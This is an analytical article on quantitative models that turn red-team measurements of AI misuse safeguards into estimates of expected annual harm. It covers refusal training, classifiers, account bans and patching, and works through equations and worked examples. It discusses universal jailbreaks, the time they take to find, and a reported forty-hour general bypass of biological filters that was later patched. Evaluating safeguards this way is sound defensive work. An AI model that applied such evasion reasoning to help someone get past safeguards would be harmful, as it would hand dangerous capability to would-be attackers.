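# Quantitative models that link the performance of misuse safeguards to expected harm

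## Why a red-team result needs a risk model

Misuse safeguards keep users from getting harmful help from an AI model. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers that block dangerous answers, or close the accounts of people who keep asking. To test these safeguards, developers and government institutes hire red teams, who try to get past them and report how they did it. The result is usually a length of time or a success rate. Quantitative misuse models try to use that result to estimate how much harm per year releasing the AI model would add, which a developer can then compare with a limit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one of these, the "uplift model".

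The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two AI systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got the first system to answer questions on biological misuse. Getting the second to do so took more than seven hours of expert work and a new method. That is about forty times the effort, which is a clear improvement. But we can't tell from this alone whether the improvement is enough to justify a release, because seven hours of expert work could correspond to very different levels of expected harm.

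How much risk a seven-hour red-team result implies depends first on whether that time yields a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets the model to answer almost any harmful request in a domain. If it does, seven hours would hardly matter to an attacker planning four months of work. But if the developer finds and closes each such method within a day, the attacker would have to keep finding new ones, and most amateurs would presumably give up. The institute's testers are specialists, and they expect that a novice would take far longer. They also warn that a model's compliance may not indicate risk at all, since their measure does not capture whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

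Refusal rates also don't directly measure how much harm a safeguard prevents. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five. Annual harm would fall by the same factor only if attackers never tried again after a refusal and every answered request did equal damage, and both assumptions are implausible.

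According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, the UK institute tested the GPT-5.6 family's safeguards over several rounds before the models were released in July 2026. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which real attackers cannot do. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. The company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That judgment may well have been right, but the public argument for it is qualitative. It holds that severe harm takes a long chain of successful steps and that the safeguards put barriers at every stage. An outsider cannot check the judgment against the test results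 without knowing how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would persist and how much the model would help them. OpenAI's internal safeguards report may contain more, but the company published only a summary.

### When a developer can no longer plead incapacity

Such an argument is usually made as a safety case. An Anthropic post that sketches safety cases for more capable models follows the UK institute in defining one as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". Because the definition includes the environment, a model behind a monitored interface would need a different case from the same model offered as a free download.

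A developer can argue that a weak model needs no safeguards against serious misuse because it could not give anyone serious help. Anthropic calls this probably the cleanest argument available for current models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence for it. Evaluators test the model on proxy tasks that they believe correlate closely with the abilities a person would need to cause severe harm. Poor results support the claim that the model could not give serious help.

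An inability case argues that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, and it fails if the model does well enough on capability evaluations. The evaluations don't have to prove that the model is dangerous, because an inability case has to rule the danger out. OpenAI reached that point with Astra in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Clymer and colleagues also start from a point where the inability case has failed. Their hypothetical developer has run capability evaluations and confirmed that the model, without safeguards, would meaningfully help someone along a path to large-scale harm. Further testing of the model without safeguards will not restore the inability case.

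The remaining option is to concede that the model could help and argue that the safeguards keep enough of that help from people who would misuse it. Whether they do depends on the software, but also on how much patience and money those people have and what they could have achieved without the model. Clymer and colleagues set the target that a capable model with safeguards should be about as risky as a weaker model without any. To check that, the developer has to replace the verbal risk levels in company safety policies, such as "high", with numbers.

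### Where the 2025 paper came from

Six people wrote the paper, which was published in May 2025. Joshua Clymer was at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation; Jonah Weinbaum was at MATS, a research training programme; and Selena Zhang was at MIT. Robert Kirk, Kimberly Mai and Xander Davies were at the UK AI Security Institute. At the time, AI companies were about to rely on safeguards more than they had before. OpenAI had recently said that its models were close to its "high" risk threshold, and Anthropic had just applied a stricter tier of protections to a new release.

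Clymer and colleagues thought the existing tests gave only patchy evidence that was hard to connect to real decisions. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a companion post from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses which metrics should measure a safeguard's effectiveness and what thresholds a developer could set on them for a given level of risk. A threshold of, say, twenty hours of red-team effort would make release decisions transparent, but a risk model is needed to explain why the threshold should be twenty hours rather than two hundred.

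The paper also extends earlier work by the institute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lays out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
2. List the safeguards.
3. Gather and document evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether all of this is sufficient.

In the fifth step, the institute recommends that developers combine their evidence into a justification and show it to third parties, but it does not explain how to combine the evidence. Clymer and colleagues follow the same five steps for a hypothetical developer and use the uplift model to do this. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and as one of several possible approaches. A June 2026 technical report from the research centre GovAI, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards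 Against Biological Misuse*, still started from the premise that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

### What the developer claims

The safety case's top-level claim is that the AI assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a certain amount of expected large-scale harm.

If twenty people a year try to cause some kind of large-scale harm, each has a 1% chance of success without AI, and each success does 100 units of damage, then expected annual harm is 20 × 0.01 × 100 = 20 units. The paper doesn't specify whether the units are deaths or money. "Expected" means an average over possible outcomes, so most years would have no harm and about one year in five would have a catastrophe of 100 units.

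Now a developer releases an AI assistant. The pre-mitigation model, which has no safeguards and answers every request, would raise each person's chance to 5% and expected harm to 100 units. The post-mitigation model, the same AI with safeguards, raises the chance to only 1.5% and expected harm to 30 units. Uplift, the increase in expected harm over a world without the AI, is 80 units without safeguards and 10 with them.

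The developer compares the 10 units of added harm with its risk threshold, the expected annual harm that it undertakes not to exceed. Clymer and colleagues write the threshold as T, but they also use T for the time an attacker invests, so T* is a clearer symbol for the threshold. They say in one place that the assistant must not "pose risk" above the threshold, and in another that it must not "increase risk" above it. If T* is 15 units, the example passes when the threshold applies to the 10 units that the AI adds, but fails when it applies to the 30 units of total harm with the AI available. The second wording fits the uplift model, because the model calculates a difference.

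The model counts only attempts by novice actors. A novice actor, which the paper also calls a "lone wolf", is an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by the route in question. The model therefore excludes trained scientists, organised groups and states, as well as efforts of two weeks or less. The developer has to argue separately, from expert assessment of the capability tests, that the assistant adds no significant risk through any of these excluded cases.

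The 2025 definitions leave out a lot for some threats. OpenAI's threat model for cyber misuse includes mid-tier nation states and cybercrime operations, and its biological threat model covers help to experts as well as novices. A company with these threat models could not adopt the 2025 definitions unchanged. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify where a few requests can do serious damage, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

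The 2025 paper also defines a universal jailbreak strictly, as an automatic procedure, or one trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into an input the model answers as if it had no restrictions. The UK institute uses the term more loosely, for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. A "universal jailbreak" found in one of its tests therefore does not necessarily mean that the safeguards failed as completely as the paper's definition requires, although the institute reports that the forbidden information extracted with the jailbreaks it found was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

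### The six safeguards in the example

The hypothetical developer uses six safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues expected frontier companies to adopt and find somewhat effective. One is refusal training, in which the developer trains the assistant to follow a written constitution that prohibits answers that might help someone along the harmful route. Two classifiers run separately from the assistant. The first checks every request and immediately rejects harmful ones. The second checks each answer together with its request and blocks harmful answers before they are sent. Both log what they block.

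Identity checks, which the paper calls KYC after the banking term "know your customer", make it hard for a banned user to open a new account, and suspicious to try. They don't block requests themselves, but without them a ban would delay an attacker by only a few minutes. A user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, and then a ban. If the logged incidents are serious enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities.

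The last two safeguards, a jailbreak bounty and vulnerability patching, maintain the others. Through the bounty, the developer pays people who report ways around the safeguards. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. For patching, the developer adds every jailbreak it discovers, whether through the bounty, the output classifier or posts on the internet, to the training data of the assistant and the classifiers, and updates these models every 24 hours. Patching matters to a risk estimate because an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak can use it only until the next update catches it, and so may have to find new ones many times over a long project.

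All six protections slow an attacker down, and the uplift model depends on this shared effect. Other protections, such as hardening critical infrastructure, leave the AI as easy to misuse as before but make an attack less likely to succeed or less damaging if it does. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their safety case, though they note that the same model could account for them by lowering the estimated chance of success or the estimated damage.

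### From attempts to harm

The estimate starts from the number of novices who make an attempt each year. They differ in how much time they are willing to put in, and the paper calls the spread of these times the willingness-to-pay distribution. A time-cost curve gives the probability of success for each amount of time. Expected annual harm is the average of that probability over all attempts, multiplied by the number of attempts and by the damage per success.

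An AI assistant changes the time-cost curve, because a novice with good help gets further in the same number of weeks. Safeguards partly reverse this change. In the model, an attacker who spends three months on the project but loses one of them to refusals, bans and the search for new jailbreaks has the same chance of success as someone who spends two months with an unrestricted assistant. The developer estimates the lost time from the evasion cost curve, which records how much time red teamers needed to get a given number of harmful requests answered.

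The hours a red team needs to get past the safeguards inform only one step of the risk model. Threat-modelling experts estimate the number of attempts, how long attackers persist, the damage a successful attack would cause and the chance that an attempt succeeds without AI. Capability tests help estimate that chance with AI. If the experts assume that ten people a year make an attempt instead of twenty, the estimated uplift halves, even though the safeguards haven't changed.

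## How the 2025 model turns evasion effort into annual harm

In the uplift model's notation, A_none is the world where nobody has deployed the AI assistant, and A_post is the world where the developer has deployed it with safeguards. R is the expected annual harm in each world, and uplift, U, is the difference:

U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)  (1)

Both risks have the same form:

R(A_none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt  (2)

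R(A_post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt  (3)

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage per successful attempt. T is the time an attacker invests, and the willingness-to-pay distribution, f_T(t), describes how common each value of t is. The time-cost curve, p(t), gives the chance of success after time t. The integral over all times from zero upwards gives the average chance of success across all attempts.

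In the paper, equation 2 has p_pre, the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, where the version above has p_none. This must be a slip, because the paper defines p_none as the curve for a world with no assistant, and equation 1 subtracts the harm in that world. The printed formula would instead compare the safeguarded assistant with the unsafeguarded one. Safeguards can only slow an attacker down in this model, so uplift would never be above zero, and every deployment would pass every threshold.

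The remaining equation is the one that uses the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), for every r  (4)

In this equation, r is the number of harmful requests the assistant has answered for the attacker so far, and Q is the number a novice would make per day with an unrestricted assistant. E(r) is the evasion cost curve, the total time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. Getting r answers would therefore take the attacker r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Under Equation 4, the attacker has the same chance of success at both times.

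Suppose an attacker makes two requests a day and loses a quarter of a day to the safeguards on each one. After 120 requests, the attacker has done 60 days of useful work and spent 30 days on evasion. The chance of success on day 90 with safeguards therefore equals the chance on day 60 without them. Repeating this for every number of requests r gives the whole post-mitigation curve, which is the pre-mitigation curve stretched to the right.

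| Input | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Threat-modelling experts |
| D | Damage per successful attempt | Threat-modelling experts |
| f_T(t) | How attempts are spread over lengths of time | Threat-modelling experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success without AI | Threat-modelling experts |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success with the unsafeguarded AI | The same experts, using capability tests |
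| Q | Harmful requests per day | The same experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to evade safeguards for r requests | Red teams |

### A worked example

The UK AI Security Institute links to an interactive version of the model in which anyone can change the inputs. In a simplified example with invented numbers, ten novices a year make an attempt (a = 10), and each success does 100 units of harm (D = 100). There are four kinds of attacker. Half of the novices stop after 30 days, 30% stop after 90 days, 15% stop after 180 days, and 5% keep going for 360 days.

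Without AI, a novice's chance of success after t days of work is p_none(t) = 0.02(t/360)², which reaches 2% at 360 days. With an unrestricted assistant, it is p_pre(t) = 0.08(t/360)², four times as high at every point. In both cases, doubling the time worked quadruples the chance. Novices would make two harmful requests a day (Q = 2), and evading the safeguards would take a quarter of a day per request, so E(r) = 0.25r.

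| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance without AI | Chance with AI, no safeguards | Chance with AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0.014% | 0.056% | 0.025% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.125% | 0.5% | 0.22% |
| 180 days | 15% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.89% |
| 360 days | 5% | 2% | 8% | 3.56% |
| **Annual harm** | | **2.19** | **8.78** | **3.90** |

The annual harm without AI is 2.19 units, which is the average chance of success (about 0.22%) multiplied by ten attempts a year and 100 units of harm per successful attack. That is roughly one successful attack every 46 years, compared with one every 11 years with the unsafeguarded assistant and one every 26 years with the safeguarded assistant.

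Uplift is 8.78 − 2.19 = 6.58 without safeguards (the inputs are rounded) and 3.90 − 2.19 = 1.71 with them. The safeguards remove 74% of the uplift but only 56% of the total harm, because 2.19 units would have occurred even without the assistant. A developer could therefore describe the same safeguards as "a 56% reduction in risk" or "a 74% reduction in uplift".

Because of the squared curve, the 5% of attackers who work for 360 days account for 46% of the harm without AI, and the half who stop after a month account for 3%. A safeguard that mainly discourages people in their first few weeks would therefore do little to reduce the total, at least with these numbers.

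### When the assistant is no longer worth using

If stronger safeguards raise the evasion time to half a day per request, an attacker who makes two requests for each day of useful work spends half of the time on evasion. Halving the useful time cuts the chance of success to a quarter, because the chance scales with the square of that time. The unrestricted assistant multiplied the chance by four, so the two effects cancel and uplift is zero.

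When each request takes a full day, the attacker loses two thirds of the time. Annual harm falls to 0.98 and uplift is −1.22. Taken at face value, this means that releasing the AI prevented more than half of the harm that novices would have caused with no AI at all.

p_post should never fall below p_none, because an attacker who finds that every answer takes a day of effort can go back to whatever people did before the assistant, with the chances given by p_none. Equation 4 has no such floor, so a developer should use the larger of p_none and the value the equation gives. Uplift is then zero at half a day per request and at any higher level of effort.

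The negative number could reflect a real effect. Attackers do not know in advance how much trouble the safeguards will cause, so a novice might waste a month on refusals before giving up on the assistant, leaving a month less for anything else. But counting this effect would give the developer credit for attackers' mistakes, and the safety case is supposed to err toward overestimating harm.

Even the floor may understate harm, because an attacker can use the assistant for only some questions. Someone could ask it the easy questions and find the hard answers elsewhere, and would do at least as well as by using it for everything or not at all.

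### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the equations. They acknowledge that some are false but say a developer can make them all conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

1. A novice can succeed only by spending at least the two weeks that define an attempt.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
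4. The AI assistant affects risk only through the time that an attempt requires.
5. Novices make the same requests that they would make to an unsafeguarded assistant, in the same order, and simply spend more time on evasion.
6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests per day and would not benefit much from more.

Assumption 1 sets the harm from short attempts to zero, though that harm could be large. Suppose a thousand people a year each tried for ten days. If the squared curve held for such short efforts, each would have about a 0.006% chance of success with an unsafeguarded assistant. Together they would add 6.17 units of annual harm, compared with 8.78 from the ten serious attempts. The assumption seems reasonable for a project that takes months of practical work regardless of what the person knows, but wrong for one that an amateur could finish in a weekend with some luck.

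Assuming that attempts are independent has little effect on the annual average, because expected harms add up whether or not attempts are correlated. Correlation by itself would only change the spread, with more quiet years and a few much worse ones. The average does change if attackers learn from each other. If one of them posts a working jailbreak on a forum, E(r) falls for everyone who reads it. Spacing attempts evenly over the year also has little effect on the average. It matters mostly when Clymer and colleagues simulate how quickly risk climbs after safeguards fail.

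Assumption 5 is probably false in a way that favours attackers. An attacker who has to work for every answer will drop the requests that are barely worth the effort, and will therefore lose less time than equation 4 implies. Clymer and colleagues partly correct for this by letting the red team start with the easiest requests when they measure E(r).

Assumption 6 has a more awkward problem. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting the number of requests per day, Q, at an upper bound to keep the safety case conservative. But if nothing else changes in equation 4, a higher Q makes the safety case less conservative, because each day of progress then requires more answers and hence more evasion, which makes the safeguards look more effective. In the worked example, at a quarter of a day per request, uplift is 3.42 if novices make one request a day, 1.71 if they make two, and zero if they make four.

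An upper bound on Q would be conservative if the developer also redrew p_pre so that a novice who gets twice as many answers a day progresses faster. It is also conservative in the part of the safety case that deals with patching, where Q limits how many answers an attacker can use before the next update closes a jailbreak. But a developer who estimates p_pre once, from capability tests, and then picks a high Q to be safe would understate the risk.

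### A cost per request or a cost paid once

So far, every request has required effort from the attacker. With a universal jailbreak, the only effort is finding it, so E(r) becomes a constant. If finding the jailbreak takes 30 days, the attacker's chance of success is zero for the first 30 days and p_pre(t − 30) after that, where t is the total number of days.

| Cost of evasion | Annual harm | Uplift | Share of unsafeguarded uplift |
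|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.78 | 6.58 | 100% |
| 0.25 day per request | 3.90 | 1.71 | 26% |
| 0.5 day per request | 2.19 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 day per request | 0.98 | −1.22 (zero with the floor) | 0% with the floor |
| 30 days, once | 6.11 | 3.92 | 59% |
| 3 days, once | 8.46 | 6.27 | 95% |

A month of one-off work to defeat the safeguards leaves 59% of the uplift in place, while a quarter of a day of evasion work per request leaves only 26%. Either takes 30 days of a 90-day attempt. In a 360-day attempt, the per-request work takes 120 days, while the one-off work still takes only 30. The most persistent attackers cause most of the harm, and one-off work has little effect on them.

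The least persistent attackers, who give up after 30 days, never finish looking for the jailbreak, so equation 4 gives them no chance of success. They could have done better without the assistant, and applying the floor to them raises uplift slightly, from 3.92 to 3.99. A developer has to apply the floor to each length of attempt separately, before averaging, because otherwise the negative contribution of some attackers would cancel part of the positive contribution of others.

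Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, since some people find a way through quickly and others take much longer, but equation 4 treats it as a single number. Using the average for that number understates the risk. Suppose that half of attackers already have a jailbreak when they start and the other half need 60 days to find one. The average is 30 days, but uplift is 4.33, compared with 3.92 if everyone needs exactly 30 days, because the time saved by the first half raises uplift more than the extra time needed by the second half lowers it. The size of the gap depends on the shape of the curve, but the average always understates the risk when the chance of success rises ever faster with time. To be safe, the developer would calculate harm for each possible value of E(r) and average the harms.

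### Ten hours of jailbreaking and a project of months

The difference between the two kinds of cost bears on a common objection to misuse safeguards, which is that a few hours spent on a jailbreak are trivial beside a project that takes months. The objection came up in February 2026, when Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that ties the company's safety measures to the capabilities of its models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He called the company's resistance to jailbreaks in a few dangerous areas a partial success story, and thought that Anthropic would not have achieved it without something like the policy. (He was also "pretty uncertain" whether it had been worth all the effort.)

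*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* quotes at length from criticism of the new policy by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka disagreed in a reply to the post. He believed people could jailbreak basically any model with roughly ten hours of effort. Anyone serious about building a biological weapon would spend vastly more time on the rest of the project, so he thought the jailbreak would be at most a minor inconvenience. He added that he had spent perhaps five hours thinking about the question and might be wrong.

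The uplift model supports his claim if an attacker has to spend the ten hours (1.25 working days) only once and then has unrestricted use of the assistant. In the worked example, the safeguards would then reduce uplift from 6.58 to 6.45, removing 2% of the risk that the assistant added. If evasion really took forty hours, they would remove 8%. With reductions this small, a developer could not honestly claim that its safeguards matter much, whatever the red team reported.

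But Habryka was mostly talking about jailbreaks for a specific question, which he thought anyone could manage with moderate effort and considered the relevant comparison. In a footnote he pointed out that nobody had published a universal jailbreak that was easy to develop, and that the UK AI Security Institute's published procedure had taken many months of work. In the equations, the effort to jailbreak a specific question counts as time spent on each request. At ten hours each, an attacker who needs two answers for each day of progress would spend two and a half days on evasion for every day of useful work. The assistant stops being worth using when that figure reaches one day, so if every answer takes ten hours, the safeguards in the example remove all of the uplift.

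The objection holds only if a handful of answers provide most of the benefit, so that an attacker would not spend ten hours on each of several hundred requests. Suppose the novice needs jailbreaks for only a dozen answers and can either do without the rest or get them without a jailbreak. Twelve jailbreaks at ten hours each take fifteen working days, and uplift is 5.11, or 78% of what it would be with no safeguards. This violates assumption 5, that attackers make all the requests they would have made to an unsafeguarded assistant. The disagreement is therefore about how the assistant's help is distributed over requests, and a red team can't settle it by measuring only the time per jailbreak.

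Other people in the discussion raised several points against the ten-hour figure itself:

- The best-known example behind it concerned a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had explicitly left out of the protections it was announcing. One commenter guessed that comparable help with biological weapons would be significantly harder to get, especially past the classifiers of 2026.
- Someone who had worked on the original example confirmed this. The same team later found a way past the filters for biological questions as well, which took something like forty person-hours. It was a general method that worked in a range of settings. They reported it, and Anthropic patched it.
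- An attacker has to send many requests to discover a jailbreak, even one that takes only ten hours, and this makes the attempt easier to notice through monitoring.
- A novice who doesn't know the right answer may not be able to tell whether the jailbroken model has given it, and might collect several plausible wrong ones along the way.

The forty-hour case shows how much uplift depends on patching, which turns a one-off effort back into a recurring one. In the worked example, the assistant stops being useful when evasion takes half of the attacker's time, so a jailbreak has to keep working for at least as long as it took to find. If every ten-hour jailbreak works for one day before the developer patches it, uplift is zero. Uplift is 4.12 if each lasts a week and 5.90 if each lasts a month. The hypothetical developer in the 2025 paper retrains its models every 24 hours, which would be fast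 enough here, but it can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. An attacker who keeps a method private and uses it sparingly might keep it working for a long time.

Monitoring is harder to represent in the equations. When a developer closes an account, the attacker has to open another, and that delay belongs in E(r). When the developer reports the attacker to the police, there may be no further attempt. Equation 4 can't represent that because it treats every effect of a safeguard as a delay, so the model probably understates what safeguards achieve in such cases. Wrong answers also delay an attacker, through failed work and false starts, and a red team will miss that delay if a grader tells its members when they have the right answer.

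Some published measures of safeguard strength are defined as one-off costs. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least a set fraction of the harmful requests in a domain. It rates safeguards as weak if this costs less than $500, moderate between $500 and $5,000, and strong above $5,000. The novices in the 2025 paper have up to $30,000, so some of them could afford to jailbreak safeguards rated strong on this scale.

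Equation 4 requires days, and how many days a dollar price represents depends on the person. Someone who has to earn $5,000 at $200 a day gives up 25 working days, which in the worked example leaves uplift of 4.28, while someone who takes the money out of savings gives up none. The price also covers only the search, so a developer can't use it to work out how long the jailbreak will last. In the ten-hour example, that duration determined whether nearly all of the uplift remained or none of it.

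### What cancels when a developer compares safeguards

The number of attempts, a, and the damage per success, D, are the inputs that nobody can test in a laboratory. They appear in equations 2 and 3 only as the product aD in front of the integral, so uplift is proportional to each.

For some purposes this means that the developer doesn't need them. Divide the uplift with safeguards by the uplift without them, and aD cancels:

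U(A_post) / U(A_pre) = ∫ (p_post − p_none) f_T dt / ∫ (p_pre − p_none) f_T dt

In the first case above, the ratio is 1.71 / 6.58, or 26%, regardless of the number of attempts per year. Experts who disagree by a factor of a hundred about how many people want to cause mass harm can therefore still agree that these safeguards remove about three quarters of whatever uplift there is. A developer can also work out which of two classifiers is better, and by how much, without estimating a or D.

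The ratio still depends on the shape of the success curves. If the chance of success rose in proportion to time, and not to its square, a quarter of a day per request would leave 56% of the uplift and not 26%. Losing a third of one's time would then cost only a third of one's chances, where under the square it costs more than half. With a one-off cost the ratio also depends on how long attackers persist. A jailbreak that takes 30 days to find leaves 79% of the uplift if everyone works for 360 days, and 26% if everyone stops after 90. (With a cost per request the lengths happen to cancel too in this example, but only because all the curves have the same shape.)

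A developer also can't decide whether to release the model from the ratio alone, because comparing uplift with the risk threshold T* requires putting aD back in. If T* were 5 units, the safeguards in the first case would pass with ten attempts a year, when uplift is 1.71 units, and fail with thirty, when it is 5.12, although they remove the same share of uplift in both.

The cancelling also fails if the AI changes the number of attempts or the damage. Assumption 4 rules this out, and it may be the least plausible of the six, since an assistant that makes a project look feasible could persuade more people to try. Suppose ten novices a year would make an attempt without the assistant and fifteen with it, whether or not it has safeguards. Safeguards that take half a day per request to evade reduced uplift to zero before, but now leave 1.10 units, because there are five more attackers, even though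 each is no more likely to succeed than before the release. At a quarter of a day per request, uplift is 3.66 out of 10.97, and the ratio rises from 26% to 33%. The ratio would rise again if the assistant also made each successful attack more damaging.

Some harm estimates do include extra attempts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm, in dollars per year, that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add, and examines which release conditions would keep it below a reference level of $1 billion. It expresses the additional attempts on each pathway as a fraction, q, of the attempts that would occur anyway, and gives these AI-enabled attempts their own success rate. On three of the pathways that rate is higher than the baseline rate, so the estimated uplift there reflects both more attempts and a higher success rate.

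A developer can't ignore the baseline, because the extra attempts are a fraction of it. The calculation is therefore repeated for baseline annual harms of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1,000 billion. A developer who suspects that its model will attract new attackers has to estimate how many there already were, even if it only wants to know what share of the uplift its safeguards remove.

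## Estimating attempts, attacker persistence and severity

Threat-modelling experts must estimate the attempt rate a, the willingness-to-pay distribution and the damage per success D without help from tests of the AI. Clymer and colleagues outline a safety case that includes the claim that the experts chose these numbers conservatively, and the only evidence listed for that claim is "expert assessment".

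When experts are asked to err on the high side, their overestimates compound because the inputs multiply. If they set a and D at ten times their best guesses, the uplift estimate comes out a hundred times higher than those guesses imply, and hardly any capable model would pass. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. A useful safety case needs roughly accurate estimates, which depend on the evidence available to the experts.

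### How many people try

Almost nobody records attempts as the model defines them. Someone who works on a plot for a month and then loses interest leaves no record. Prosecutions cover only the people the police caught, and incident databases mostly cover cases that reached the news.

The best-known biological attacks don't help much either. Followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella in 1984, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in 1993, and someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Organised groups were behind the first two, and the FBI blamed the letters on a microbiologist at an Army laboratory. The model covers only novices acting alone, so none of these cases would count towards *a*.

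A record with no successful attacks still sets an upper limit on their rate. If attacks succeed at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n. Twenty-five years without a success by a novice would therefore be good evidence against a rate above 0.12 a year, but would not rule out a lower one. At the worked example's pre-AI rate of 0.022 successes a year, there would be no successes in 25 years 58% of the time. Rates five times higher or a hundred times lower would also be consistent with such a record.

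The record also constrains only the product of the number of attempts and the average chance of success. Ten attempts a year with a 0.22% chance each would fit it as well as a thousand with a 0.0022% chance each. But if capability tests put the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant at 0.39% in both cases, expected harm would be 3.9 units a year with ten attempts and 390 with a thousand.

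Cybercrime is much better documented than biological misuse. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, observed data can anchor estimates of attack frequency, success rates and damage in cyber, so analysts can correct a wrong estimate, but in biology they can observe none of the three. Totals for cyber still differ widely. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, reporting $16.6 billion in losses, while the paper estimates worldwide cyber harm at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one includes spending on defence and leaves out stolen intellectual property. Most of these losses also come from ordinary crime, and the frequency of fraud is weak evidence of how often someone tries to cause a catastrophe.

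Few published estimates approximate the attempt rate for large-scale harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that malicious theft of pathogens could occur once every 50 to 200 years, and notes that such estimates are heavily contested. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but that figure combines the attempt rate with the success rate.

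The most detailed estimates concern computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, split the risk into capability, willingness and damage. To estimate willingness, they asked four cybersecurity experts and thirteen superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that at least one actor of a given type would release a data-damaging worm within a year if it could. The table compares their median answers with the researchers' own.

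| Type of actor | Researchers | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist hacker | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hacker | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The agreement about individuals has some historical basis. Halstead and Righetti count four to nine destructive worm attacks by individuals between 1998 and 2005. Their survey suggests there are about a million hobbyist hackers, and only one of them has to be willing to launch such an attack.

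These probabilities are hard to convert into a. If attacks arrive independently at a steady rate, a probability q of at least one attack per year corresponds to −ln(1 − q) attacks per year. For teams of ten, the researchers' 4% means about 0.04 attacks per year and the superforecasters' 90% means 2.3, more than fifty times as many. For hobbyists, 99% means 4.6 per year, but respondents who expected 500 would also have answered close to 100%, and the uplift for 500 attempts would be a hundred times the uplift for five.

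### From possible misuse to observed misuse

Developers can also learn about attackers by watching how people use models that are already available. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) organises research on the likelihood of malicious use into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. These stages correspond roughly to parts of a quantitative safety case, though the framework doesn't produce a number.

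| Stage | Question | Typical methods | Closest part of the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Red-teaming, probing by other AI models | Inability case |
| Performance | How well, compared with other tools? | Benchmarks, experiments, cost models | p_none and p_pre |
| Observed use | Do people use it for this? | Monitoring by the provider, investigations, incident databases | a, and part of f_T |

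Researchers can study plausibility and performance before a release, but neither stage shows who will attempt misuse. In the observed-use stage, Goldstein and Sastry ask who uses the system, for what, and how often. Analysts have often guessed wrong about this. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption source code would let the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

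Data on observed use have their own biases. Many malicious uses go undetected, and if these differ systematically from the detected ones, collecting more reports can make the bias worse. Attackers who did not use one generation of models may use the next. Goldstein and Sastry conclude that some uncertainty will always remain.

A developer that monitors its service could count the accounts that repeatedly ask for help with a harmful project and measure how long they keep trying after refusals. This would probably be the best evidence available on people who attack through an AI assistant. It wouldn't show how many of them did more than ask, or how many attempts there would be without the assistant, which is also an input to the model.

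### When the AI changes who tries

To drop the assumption that releasing the AI changes neither the number of attempts nor the attackers' persistence, write a(A) for the attempt rate when AI system A is available, and P(A) for the average chance of success:

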